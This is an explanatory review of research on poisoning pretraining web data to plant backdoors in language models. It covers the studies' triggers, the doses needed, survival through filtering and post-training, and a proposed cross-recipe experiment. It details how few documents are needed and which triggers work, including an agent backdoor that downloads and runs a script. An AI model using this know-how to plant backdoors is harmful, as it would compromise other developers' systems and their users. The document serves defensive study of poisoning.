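# Testing whether poisoned web text plants the same backdoor in different developers' language models, without access to their training pipelines

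## The question and the path from web page to triggered model

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of text, much of it copied from the public web, so anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of influencing what the model learns. Doing so deliberately is called data poisoning. Several companies gather training text from the same web, but researchers do not yet know whether one batch of poisoned text would plant the same hidden behaviour in all of their models. The companies' own engineers could find out most easily, but the companies disclose little about how they train their models, so everyone else has to study the question from outside.

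### Training, poisoning and backdoors

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to better predict each next token. The resulting model can continue a document but has not learned to hold a conversation. Post-training turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that runs commands and operates other software. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a typical post-training sequence, training first on example conversations, then on pairs of answers in which people preferred one, and finally on tasks whose solutions a program can check. A pipeline is everything a developer does, from collecting text to releasing a model. A recipe is one set of choices within a pipeline, such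 as the corpus (the body of training text), the filters, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, and the post-training method.

A poisoned document is a text written so that a model trained on it learns a behaviour of the author's choosing. That behaviour is a backdoor if the model shows it only in response to a trigger, which is a particular string or situation. In published experiments the planted behaviours include producing gibberish, switching from English to German and, in the work of Hu and colleagues, running a command that the attacker picked. Some triggers are strings so rare that no ordinary user would type them, so the attacker must place them somewhere the model will read them. Others occur in ordinary use. Hu and colleagues used file paths containing the name of an AI company, which come from the victim's own request.

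A backdoored model behaves normally without the trigger, so standard evaluations can miss the backdoor, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Hu and colleagues' results support this. Their poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model of the same size.

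An outsider's text usually enters a language model through pretraining. Companies tend to curate their post-training data privately, but pretraining text includes personal websites and blog posts that anyone can write, according to the AI developer Anthropic. A web page can also reach a chatbot by retrieval, when the chatbot looks the page up to answer a user's question. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), explains that a company can block an offending site from retrieval, but once a model has absorbed the text in training, the only sure remedy is to train it again. An outside tester can easily confuse the two routes, since either can put a planted phrase into a chatbot's answer.

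### What companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that drop may not reflect growing secrecy, because the indicators changed between editions and some companies were new to the list, but the index also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose. Training data was one of the subjects companies were most opaque about. The indicators for it cover information that an outsider studying poisoning would want: the name of the developer's web crawler (the program that collects pages), how the developer processes what it collects, and whether the data is described in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it.

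An outsider who has a model's weights, the file of parameters that lets anyone run it, can query the model without limit and still not know which pages it was trained on. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release weights, but they averaged 30 on the index.

Secrecy constrains attackers too. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who doesn't know the model's architecture, its tokenizer, the mixture of clean training data or the format of the conversations the model will eventually have. This attacker cannot tailor text to each company, so it is realistic to study a single batch written for all of them. Their experiment shows that the attack can work without knowledge of the training recipe. However, they ran essentially one recipe at three model sizes, so they did not measure whether the same documents work across several recipes.

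### The five steps

For a planted text to end up as a working backdoor at one developer, five things must happen in order:

1. someone publishes it;
2. the developer collects it;
3. the developer's filters keep it;
4. the model learns to connect the trigger with the behaviour;
5. the connection is still active after post-training.

Collection can fail for technical reasons. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that releases a new crawl of roughly 2 billion items each month. DFRLab checked it for pages from Glassbridge, a network of sites that spreads Chinese state media, and found that Common Crawl had archived many of them without their text. The text appears only after a browser runs the page's script, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run scripts.

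Filters then remove duplicates, text in unwanted languages and pages that score badly for quality. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available measurement of this part of the path. It studied text planted in readers' comments, using stored copies of web pages to avoid touching live sites. Of the pages sampled from Common Crawl, 3.4% carried comments. When planted text replaced those comments, 71.9% of it survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of what survived also passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13%, or about one document in the corpus for every 770 pages sampled. That figure is for the openly published filters used to build the Dolma 3 corpus, and Graf and colleagues caution that other pipelines may give different results.

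A model does not necessarily learn from every page in a web archive. DFRLab gave the opening sentences of known articles to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without post-training, and checked whether it completed them. It completed almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. DFRLab could not recover any text from a Russian influence operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them, and outsiders cannot tell which. Reciting an article is also different from having a backdoor, which requires only that the model has learned a response to a trigger.

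Evidence on the fifth step is mixed. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and found that three of four kinds of attack measurably persisted through post-training. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated a language-switching backdoor with a small simulated round of safety training. In the newest experiment, Hu and colleagues put models through complete, clean post-training. Their 4-billion-parameter model ran the planted command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was the ordinary file path, and on 10.5% when it was the rare string. The backdoor was barely visible after pretraining and emerged only once post-training had taught the model the format of a conversation. Researchers who find no backdoor in a model before post-training may therefore have tested too early.

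### One batch of documents, two developers

The first three steps act on single documents and determine the dose, which is how many copies of the planted text, or documents containing it, reach training. The last two steps depend on the dose and the rest of the training recipe. An example with invented numbers shows how the same documents can lead to different outcomes for different developers.

Suppose someone publishes 1,000 poisoned documents. Developer A collects 60% of them and keeps half of those, so 300 reach training. Developer B also collects 60%, but its stricter filters keep only a tenth of those, so 60 reach training. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple gibberish backdoor at every model size they tried, and 100 were not. By that standard, the 1,000 documents would plant the backdoor in A's model but not in B's.

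The outcome depends on how many documents the author publishes. Overall, A keeps 30% of them and B keeps 6%, so A reaches a dose of 250 after 834 published documents and B only after 4,167. With 834 to 1,666 published documents, A receives at least 250 and B at most 100, so the backdoor should appear only in A's model. With 4,167 or more, it should appear in both. Between those ranges, B's dose is between 100 and 250, where Souly and colleagues tested no models. If an experimenter plants a few hundred documents and finds the backdoor in one company's model but not in another's, the result applies to that number of documents, and planting more might have put the backdoor in both.

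The threshold is less firm than the example suggests. It was measured before post-training, for one easy behaviour, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues tried to plant a harder behaviour with a rare-string trigger. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the model produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts after post-training. A and B could therefore receive equal doses and still end up with different results, because their recipes differ at the fourth or fifth step.

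### Transfer as a joint probability

Cross-developer transfer means that the same poisoned documents produce the same backdoor, with the same trigger and behaviour, in models from different developers. For two developers, its probability is P(A and B), where A and B are the events that the backdoor works in each developer's model. This equals the product of the two separate probabilities only if the events are independent, and they are not independent when the developers take text from the same place.

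Suppose A and B both depend on one crawl, which includes the planted text with probability 0.5. If the crawl includes it, the backdoor works at each developer with probability 0.8, and what happens at one then has no bearing on the other. If the crawl misses it, neither model can learn anything. Then:

- P(A) = P(B) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4
- the product of the separate probabilities = 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16
- P(A and B) = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32

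The product is too low because it counts the crawl's chance of missing the text twice, when there was only one crawl. Because A and B share that crawl, finding the backdoor at A also raises B's chance from 0.4 to 0.8, since the crawl must have included the text.

Multiplying the developers' separate probabilities of a working backdoor underestimates the chance that all the backdoors work when the developers share a crawl. The error grows as the crawl becomes less likely to include the poisoned text. Suppose the crawl includes the text with probability *c*, and each backdoor then works independently of the others. For two developers, the true joint probability is 1/*c* times the product, so at *c* = 0.01 the product is a hundred times too small. The error also grows with the number of developers. If *c* is 0.5 and each backdoor works with probability 0.8 once the text is included, the chance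 that all five developers' backdoors work is 0.5 × 0.8⁵, about 0.16, while multiplying the separate probabilities gives 0.4⁵, about 0.01.

Graf and colleagues report that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other widely used open corpora. It is unknown how much the leading companies rely on Common Crawl, and they may run their own crawlers that cover different parts of the web.

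Dependence can also make the joint probability lower than the product. Suppose a planted text is equally likely to be in English or French, A keeps only English, and B keeps only French. Each developer keeps the text with probability 0.5, so the product is 0.25, but the probability that both keep it is zero. Finding out whether the same documents poison both developers' models therefore requires following those documents to both, because separate success rates, however precise, cannot show this.

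### Three ways to study it from outside

One research design is to rebuild training pipelines in the open, with known data and filters, and add the poison by hand. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a suite of English-French models, reports doing this with harmless triggers in the models' pretraining data. Each planted sample appeared only once during training, yet the language-switching trigger still worked at a high rate in later tests.

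Another approach is to plant harmless marked text on the web and question the companies' models after release. Such a text, called a canary, is randomly chosen so that its publisher can later test whether a model contains it. A conditional canary imitates a backdoor by teaching a harmless response to a harmless trigger. The idea borrows from work on tracing the use of datasets. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) altered fewer than 0.005% of the training tokens so that models trained on them learned secret responses to secret prompts. They could then show with very high statistical confidence that a model had used the data. The researchers trained those models themselves, however, whereas a canary on the open web must first get through a company's collection and filtering.

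The remaining design searches released models for backdoors that someone else may already have planted. DFRLab's audit was similar, but it looked for memorised propaganda and started from known articles, whereas someone searching for backdoors usually does not know the trigger.

The designs differ in how much harm they could do and in how much of the path researchers can observe. Rebuilding a pipeline from a published recipe lets researchers examine each step separately. Planting and searching test the companies' actual models, but give one combined result for several steps.

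| Step | Rebuilding pipelines in the open | Planting harmless marked text | Searching released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Simulated | Yes, with known dates and numbers | No |
| Collected | Yes, for public crawls | At a company, only through the final result | No |
| Kept after filtering | Yes, for published filters | Only through the final result | No |
| Learned | Yes, before post-training | Only through the final result | Only if the search finds the trigger |
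| Still active after post-training | Yes, for published methods | Yes, for harmless responses | Only if the search finds the trigger |

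## Rebuilding the pipelines in the open, and what has been found so far

Researchers who train a model themselves know which poisoned documents are in its training data. They can also train a clean twin, a second model built from the same data without those documents, and compare the two. This comparison isn't possible in the other designs, because outsiders can't make a company retrain its model without the poisoned pages.

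A twin is valuable because models respond strangely to strange input for many reasons. If a company's chatbot answers a rare string with gibberish, a poisoned document may be the cause, but the string might also confuse any model of that kind. If a poisoned model produces gibberish and its twin does not, the poison is the likely explanation. Its effect is the difference between two rates on the same triggered prompts:

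effect = P(behaviour | trigger, poisoned model) − P(behaviour | trigger, clean twin)

Hu and colleagues trained a clean model at each of their three sizes, and none of these ever produced the planted command on a triggered prompt. When they gave the poisoned models prompts without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of answers after post-training. Clean models show some other behaviours at rates well above zero. Zhang and colleagues tried to make models favour one product over a rival. Even a clean model will favour one of two printer brands, so they reported only how much more often the poisoned model favoured the target than the clean one did.

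### What Pythia and OLMo make public

Researchers can rebuild a pipeline only if somebody has published it. Pythia, a family of models from the non-profit group EleutherAI, comes with its complete training code, checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training) and optimizer states. The optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, and its state is the record of past adjustments it uses to choose the next one. Without the optimizer state, a researcher can continue training from a checkpoint, but the model may not develop as it did in the original run. With both, the researcher can resume the original run partway through, add poisoned text and see what changes.

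Souly and colleagues did this with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. For most of these experiments, they started from the checkpoint saved about halfway through the original run, after 71,000 of 143,000 batches. (A batch is the group of texts a model processes before each adjustment, here 1,024 of them.) They therefore didn't have to repeat the first half of the run, and they could use the published Pythia model as the unpoisoned comparison instead of training one. One of their poisoned versions scored within a percentage point of the original on each of eight standard benchmarks.

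The Allen Institute for AI has published more of the training pipeline for its OLMo models. Zhang and colleagues used the official OLMo training code and sampled 100 billion tokens from Dolma, about 5% of the corpus behind the first OLMo models. They kept two of OLMo's model sizes, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and built three more by changing the dimensions of the network. For OLMo 3, the institute also published its post-training process, and Hu and colleagues copied the structure of that process for their agent.

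Open training data also lets researchers check what a model was trained on. *Gaperon* used a search tool called InfiniGram to look for questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, in the training data of two OLMo generations. About 24% of the questions appeared word for word in the data for OLMo 2, against 1% for OLMo 1. Researchers studying poisoning could search for a planted text in the same way and count how many copies the data contains.

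### How much poison a model needs

Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether poison in the pretraining data alone could still affect a finished chatbot. They planted four behaviours, each in a separate set of models. Three were backdoors, in which a trigger made the model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt (which might be confidential) or comply with a harmful request. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favour certain products and state some false facts. In each case the poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens, or 100 million tokens. For gibberish they also tried smaller shares, down to 0.0001%, and the backdoor clearly survived post-training at 0.001% and above.

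An attacker can choose how many poisoned documents to publish but not the size of a developer's corpus, so it matters whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the corpus. Souly and colleagues designed their main experiment to test this. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for matching the amount of data to the size of a model. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. Each of these eight set-ups received 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The team repeated every combination with three random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a training run), for a total of 72 models.

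They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. Text is visibly degraded when perplexity rises by 50 after the trigger, and with 250 poisoned documents it rose by more than 200 for every model size. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model learned the backdoor from a share more than twenty times smaller, which is strong evidence that the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage, at least for this behaviour.

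The two experiments roughly agree when both doses are measured in tokens. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor clearly worked at 1 million poisoned tokens, and the next lower dose tested was 100,000. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and their backdoor failed with 100 documents (about 168,000 tokens) and worked with 250 (about 420,000). The two teams used different documents, and one tested after post-training while the other tested before it. Gibberish is also about the easiest thing to teach a model, so the agreement may not extend to other behaviours.

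*Gaperon* tested many more poisoned samples in much longer training runs. Its models have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters and trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, whereas Souly and colleagues' longest run had 260 billion. Its developers mention only one similar effort, another team's Hubble models, which trained on up to 500 billion tokens. *Gaperon*'s developers planted two harmless triggers, which switch the output from English to French or German, with 25,600 poisoned samples for each. On 1,000 held-out texts, the French trigger worked in 91.2% of cases for the smallest model, 98.9% for the middle one and 99.3% for the largest, and the German trigger in 89.6%, 98.3% and 99.0%. Zhang and colleagues had suggested that developers plant benign backdoors in their own large runs so that others could study them, and *Gaperon* comes close to doing this.

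But 25,600 samples is about a hundred times the number that sufficed for gibberish, and *Gaperon* did not try a smaller number, so the experiment cannot show how few would have been enough. It also has no otherwise identical model without the triggers to compare against, since every model in the suite contains them. A second set of training runs would have been difficult, because the project took 15 months and more than a million GPU hours (a GPU is the kind of chip developers use to train models). *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), a later study of the same models, used a control that needed less compute. It used ten fake triggers for each language, with the same number of tokens as the real ones, to separate the effect of the trigger from that of any odd string of the same length.

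For harder behaviours, 250 documents do not seem to be enough. Hu and colleagues tried that dose in five combinations of model size and trigger, and the command never appeared after post-training. With 50,000 documents and a rare-string trigger, the smallest model produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 0.6% of prompts, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters did so on 20.8%. Either the harder behaviour or the full round of post-training could explain the difference from Souly and colleagues' result. Separating the two explanations would require putting a gibberish backdoor through Hu and colleagues' pipeline.

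### What later training does to a backdoor

Much of a model's training may come after the last poisoned document, and that training can weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues measured this with a backdoor that made Pythia switch from English to German. They trained until the trigger worked almost every time, then continued on clean data for at least 1,700 more batches. The attack success rate started near 100% in three runs that had received different concentrations of poison, and it fell slowly but differently in each. One run lost the backdoor faster than another at first but had the higher rate after 3,000 batches. With only three runs to compare, the researchers did not propose a general rule.

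They also inserted five fully poisoned batches just before the end of Pythia's original schedule and let the model finish training on clean data. The success rate declined roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each doubling of clean training lowered it by about the same amount. The amount of clean data before the poison made little difference, since about four poisoned batches were enough to plant the backdoor whether the model had already seen 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches.

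An outsider can't control when a developer's model trains on a planted page. If the developer shuffles its data, poisoned documents are spread throughout the run, as they were in the 72 models, and the model keeps relearning the backdoor to the end. Many developers now finish pretraining with a phase of selected high-quality text, which would probably contain no poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues point out that nobody knows how such a phase affects a backdoor. Two companies could therefore train on the same number of poisoned documents and end up with backdoors of different strength.

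Post-training is a more direct test, because developers use it to change how the model behaves. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The gibberish backdoor survived, and some models still answered up to 100% of triggered prompts with gibberish. The prompt-repeating backdoor also survived. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, it revealed more of the prompt than a handwritten extraction request did in clean models. The backdoor for harmful requests did not measurably survive, but its trigger often made the poisoned model produce incoherent text, which the clean model did not do.

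Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated the German backdoor with simulated safety training, but their test was unusually favourable to the defender. They trained the model directly against the planted behaviour, using 2,000 German questions answered in English, which a developer who did not know about the backdoor would have little reason to do. When Souly and colleagues applied the same treatment to a backdoored version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30% but did not remove the backdoor.

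In both experiments where a backdoor faded, the post-training taught the opposite of the poison. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and the German-English examples taught the model to stay in English. Ordinary post-training contains nothing so directly opposed to producing gibberish or repeating a prompt when a particular string appears. This could explain the pattern, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that their backdoor failed because their models had too little training to answer harmful requests coherently.

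Hu and colleagues' pipeline contained nothing aimed at the planted command. They trained on about 135,000 example conversations, half on command-line work and half general, plus 15,000 safe answers, then on 9,369 preference pairs and finally on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check. The later stages barely changed the backdoor's success rate in 32 tries, which for the largest model and the ordinary file-path trigger was 92.0% after the conversations, 91.3% after the preference pairs and 92.7% after the tasks.

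The three models with this trigger averaged 30.2% before post-training, but one had reached 85.0% and another only 1.3%. Models trained with the same recipe can therefore differ in whether a backdoor is visible before post-training.

### One try or thirty-two

Hu and colleagues' headline figure of 92.7% is not comparable with the 99% from *Gaperon* because it is a Pass@32 rate, which allows 32 tries at each prompt. Pass@32 is relevant to an attacker whose trigger reaches an agent many times and who needs only one success. The team also reported Pass@1, the share of all answers that contain the command, which is closer to the single-answer rates in the other studies. The table shows both measures for the more effective of the team's two kinds of poisoned document, at 0.1% of the training tokens and after all post-training.

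| Trigger | Parameters | At least one success in 32 tries | Success on a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary file path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary file path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

In the most strongly affected 4-billion-parameter model with the rare-string trigger, 3.96% of tries succeeded and Pass@32 was 20.0%. If every try on every prompt had the same independent 3.96% chance of success, Pass@32 would be 1 − (1 − 0.0396)³², or about 73%. The command must therefore have appeared in about one answer out of five on a fifth of the prompts, and never on the rest.

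A tester who knows the trigger would have a 20% chance of revealing the backdoor by sending the model one triggered prompt 32 times, and about a 73% chance by sending 32 different triggered prompts once each.

### Model size, trigger and chance

In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, larger models were more vulnerable on average, for both triggers. Souly and colleagues, however, found no effect of size for the gibberish backdoor, and Zhang and colleagues found one only for the backdoor that repeats the prompt. In *Gaperon* the rates rise with size, but the two larger models are so close to 100% that they are hard to compare, and they did not train on the same amount of text.

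Hu and colleagues' trend does not hold in their own extra runs at lower doses. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger, the models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters produced the command in at least one of 32 tries on 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of prompts, respectively. Each model trained on a corpus suited to its size, and each figure comes from a single model, so the result may be due to the random seed.

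Results can vary widely from seed to seed. Hu and colleagues trained three 1.7-billion-parameter models for the file-path trigger, using the same recipe and dose but different seeds. After post-training, their Pass@32 ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. If a researcher used the same poisoned documents in two different recipes, trained one model with each and got these two figures, the difference would look like an effect of the recipe, though chance alone can produce it. A transfer experiment therefore needs several seeds per recipe, or a behaviour that varies less from seed to seed.

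The ordinary file path worked far better than the rare string at every size. One reason may be that the file path is a pattern rather than a fixed string. The backdoor worked almost as well on paths that never appeared in the poison (92.0%, measured after the example conversations) as on those that did (92.2%), so the models had learned to react to the company's name in a path.

The test prompts may be another reason. File paths appeared in requests to set something up, and the planted command, which downloads and runs a script, is a natural answer to such requests. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, from which the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing. Their trigger-free checks used only these unrelated tasks and a standard set of command-line questions, not setup requests with another company's name in the path. Results from the clean models show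 that the poison was necessary for the command to appear, but it is unclear how much of the 92.7% depends on the company's name and how much on the type of request.

The rest of the training data may also determine whether a trigger works. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) could not reliably analyse the German trigger in *Gaperon*'s 8-billion-parameter model, because the model was trained on too little German. It cites an earlier conclusion that a trigger of this kind only works if the model already has some command of the target language. If so, a developer that removes most German text would be less exposed to a German-switching backdoor even if every poisoned document got through. The amount of German needed cannot be very large, though, since the same model switched to German in 98.3% of *Gaperon*'s tests.

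### Poisoned fine-tuning data and models from different developers

In all the pretraining experiments, the researchers either trained their own models from scratch or continued training from an open checkpoint. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a smaller dataset, is much cheaper. Some companies sell it as a service for their own models, so researchers can directly compare different developers' models.

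Souly and colleagues built a fine-tuning set that taught a model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, and used it to fine-tune Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They then repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, using questions from the same source and also checking that the model refused them without the trigger. The backdoor worked in both models, but GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples. OpenAI does not publish how its service trains a model, so the researchers could only list possible reasons, including the size of the model and the learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the parameters.

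They had evidence that the learning rate can matter. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, using sets of 1,000 examples, and varied the service's learning-rate setting. At the highest setting, 20 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, while the lowest setting required 90 poisoned examples. An outsider would not normally know which learning rate a developer used. The effect may be smaller in pretraining. When the team poisoned Pythia at different checkpoints with the original learning rates, the backdoor took hold after roughly the same number of batches, though less smoothly when the rate was high.

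In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) present a newer fine-tuning attack designed to work across models. It adapts subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up some of that model's traits even though the text seems unrelated to them. They report that the attack works whichever model wrote the poisoned data and whichever model trains on it, and that it can plant behaviours that only a password triggers. It also survived all 11 data-level defences they tried, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. Of the results here, this one comes closest to cross-developer transfer.

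The abstract names no models, however, so the claim covers only the developers included in the experiments. A fine-tuning set also reaches the model whole, because whoever runs the fine-tuning chooses it, whereas web text has to get through collection and filtering first. Draganov and colleagues have shown at most that one dataset can affect several models once they train on it, which is necessary for transfer between developers but far from sufficient.

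### Four studies, four sets of poison

Each pretraining study used its own poison and training recipe. The table has two rows for Souly and colleagues because their two main experiments differed in both.

| Study | Models | Training data | Planted behaviour | Dose | Tested after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | OLMo design, 0.6 to 7 billion parameters | 100 billion tokens from Dolma | Gibberish, repeating the prompt, harmful compliance, changed beliefs | 0.1% of tokens, and less for gibberish | Yes |
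| Souly and colleagues, from scratch | 0.6 to 13 billion parameters | 6 to 260 billion tokens | Gibberish | 100, 250 or 500 documents | No |
| Souly and colleagues, resumed | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | Continuation of Pythia's own run | Switching to German | Several concentrations | Small simulated safety training |
| *Gaperon* | 1.5 to 24 billion parameters | 2 to 4 trillion tokens, mainly English, French and code | Switching to French or German | 25,600 samples per trigger | No rate reported |
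| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3 design, 0.6 to 4 billion parameters | Mostly 100 billion tokens from FineWeb | Running a command | Up to 0.1% of tokens | Yes |

No two rows share a set of documents, even where two studies planted the same behaviour. Souly and colleagues reused the gibberish backdoor from Zhang and colleagues but wrote new documents for it, using ordinary text instead of imitated conversations.

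The form of the documents can matter as much as anything in the recipe. Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing them, keeping the behaviour, the dose and the rest of the training unchanged. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, one way gave a Pass@32 of 92.7% and the other 3.2%. If two studies use different documents and different recipes and get different results, either difference could be responsible. If both plant the backdoor, both recipes are vulnerable, but not necessarily to the other study's documents.

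The two language-switching experiments come closest to an exception. The UK AI Security Institute, where several members of Souly's team work, supplied the data for *Gaperon*'s triggers, and *Gaperon* thanks Souly and two of Souly's co-authors in its acknowledgements. Both experiments used three Latin words as a trigger, but the published descriptions do not establish whether the words were the same. At most one of *Gaperon*'s two triggers could match, because Souly and colleagues planted only a switch to German.

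Even if the two experiments used identical words, they would not make a proper transfer test. Souly and colleagues put the poison into a short stretch of a resumed run, while *Gaperon*'s developers spread it through whole runs. The doses also differed, and only one experiment has a matching model trained without the poison. If the institute still has both sets of documents, comparing them would at least show whether the same backdoor has already appeared in two separately developed families of models.

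The four studies are also not fully independent. Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote three of them, and the fourth got its poison from the team behind one of those three. The results may still be right, but the researchers may share assumptions about what a realistic poison looks like, and no group without ties to them has yet checked the main findings.

All four studies inserted the poison directly into the training data, without having a crawler collect the documents or running them through the filters that had cleaned the rest of the corpus. They therefore skipped the first three of the five steps from web page to backdoor. Developers may differ most in how they filter, and *Gaperon*'s separate comparison of quality filters shows that some filters rank the same texts far higher than others do.

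Computing time is one reason each team stayed with a single recipe. Hu and colleagues report that pretraining their largest model took four and a half days on 16 Nvidia H200 chips, or 72 chip-days, and that the two smaller ones took about 30 and 18 chip-days. Their main experiment has 36 poisoned models, one for every combination of three sizes, two triggers, two kinds of document and three seeds. That comes to roughly 1,430 chip-days before post-training. A second corpus or a second tokenizer would have doubled that.

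Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison-generating scripts so that anyone who runs them gets an exact copy of the poisoned documents, and they announced plans to release the scripts along with 105 model checkpoints. A team with a different corpus and tokenizer could then train on the same documents and compare its models with the originals.

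## How to run the same poisoned documents through different open recipes

No published study has put one set of poisoned documents through several pretraining recipes and counted how many of the models acquired the backdoor. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey of backdoors that exploit a model's step-by-step reasoning, states that backdoors planted in one model family rarely carry over to others, because different architectures, corpora and post-training produce different internal representations. It also calls "poison-once, attack-many" methods an open research problem, so the claim is closer to an expectation than a result. The claim may also matter less here, because different representations are an obstacle to copying a finished backdoor between models, whereas each developer's model would learn the backdoor from the same text, much as models with different internals all learn the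 same capital cities.

### The experiment

The researchers would:

1. write one set of documents with a harmless payload and leave it unchanged from then on;
2. choose several recipes that differ in the ways developers differ;
3. add the documents to each recipe's training data at several doses;
4. train a clean twin for every recipe;
5. repeat the poisoned runs with several random seeds;
6. post-train every model and test it on prompts with the trigger, without it, and with a similar string in its place.

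Souly and colleagues used similar strings in this way to check that their backdoors were precise. Here they would also help show that models trained with two different recipes had learned the same trigger.

The payload has to be comparable across recipes. Switching to German is a poor choice if one corpus contains much less German than another. Gibberish is awkward because researchers have measured it by perplexity per token, and different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Having the model answer the trigger with a fixed, harmless sentence avoids both problems, since a program can check whether the sentence appears.

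### Source corpus

A different corpus surrounds the poison with different clean text, and a larger one gives the model more training during which it can forget a rare pattern. The evidence on corpus size is mixed, since it made no difference to Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor but did affect memorisation in *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025). *Hubble* planted book passages, invented biographies and test questions in the training data of models with 8 billion parameters. With the same number of copies, a model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised the planted text less well than one trained on 100 billion.

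Both results could be right. To recite a passage, a model has to memorize its exact wording, but to learn a backdoor it needs only the one rule that all the poisoned documents share. Gibberish may also be so easy to learn that dilution hardly matters. A fixed sentence falls between the two, so its behaviour is hard to predict.

Most large open corpora draw on Common Crawl, and much of the difference between them comes from filtering. To vary the corpus separately from the filtering, researchers could compare English web text with a mixture like *Gaperon*'s, which adds French and code.

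### Quality filters

Filters differ widely in how much text they keep. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied several published filters to the same random sample of Common Crawl text. An English-language filter kept 28.2% of the tokens. The rules used to build RefinedWeb, an open corpus, kept 13%, and the full DCLM-Baseline process, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier, kept 2.1%. If poisoned documents were kept at the same rates as average text, about 130 of every 1,000 would remain under RefinedWeb's rules and about 21 under DCLM-Baseline.

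But poisoned documents are not average text, so a filter may pass them more or less often. Graf and colleagues measured how many pages with their planted comments passed each stage. Simple rules about length, symbols and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, the language filter let through 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier let through 47.1% of the pages that passed the language filter. With the planted text, 5.5% of pages passed all three stages, similar to the 7.2% that passed with their original comments. These filters evaluate whole pages, and the planted text averaged only 37.5 words, so the rest of the page probably determined most outcomes.

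*Gaperon* reports the most informative experiment on how classifiers differ, although it concerned leaked test questions rather than poison. The developers wanted to know why far more exam questions had ended up in the data for OLMo 2 than in the data for OLMo 1. They took 15 items from MMLU (three from each of five subjects), 10 from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 10 from GPQA (difficult science questions). They turned each item into a separate document containing the question, any answer choices and the solution, and hid the 35 documents among 99,965 web documents from FineWeb.

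Four classifiers then ranked all 100,000 documents by quality. Two were small, fast models that had filtered the data for OLMo 1 and OLMo 2 (the latter is the DCLM classifier). The other two were larger neural networks built for the FineWeb-Edu corpus and for *Gaperon* itself. The DCLM classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K item in its top 5%. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also ranked the benchmark items consistently high, while the *Gaperon* classifier did not noticeably favour them.

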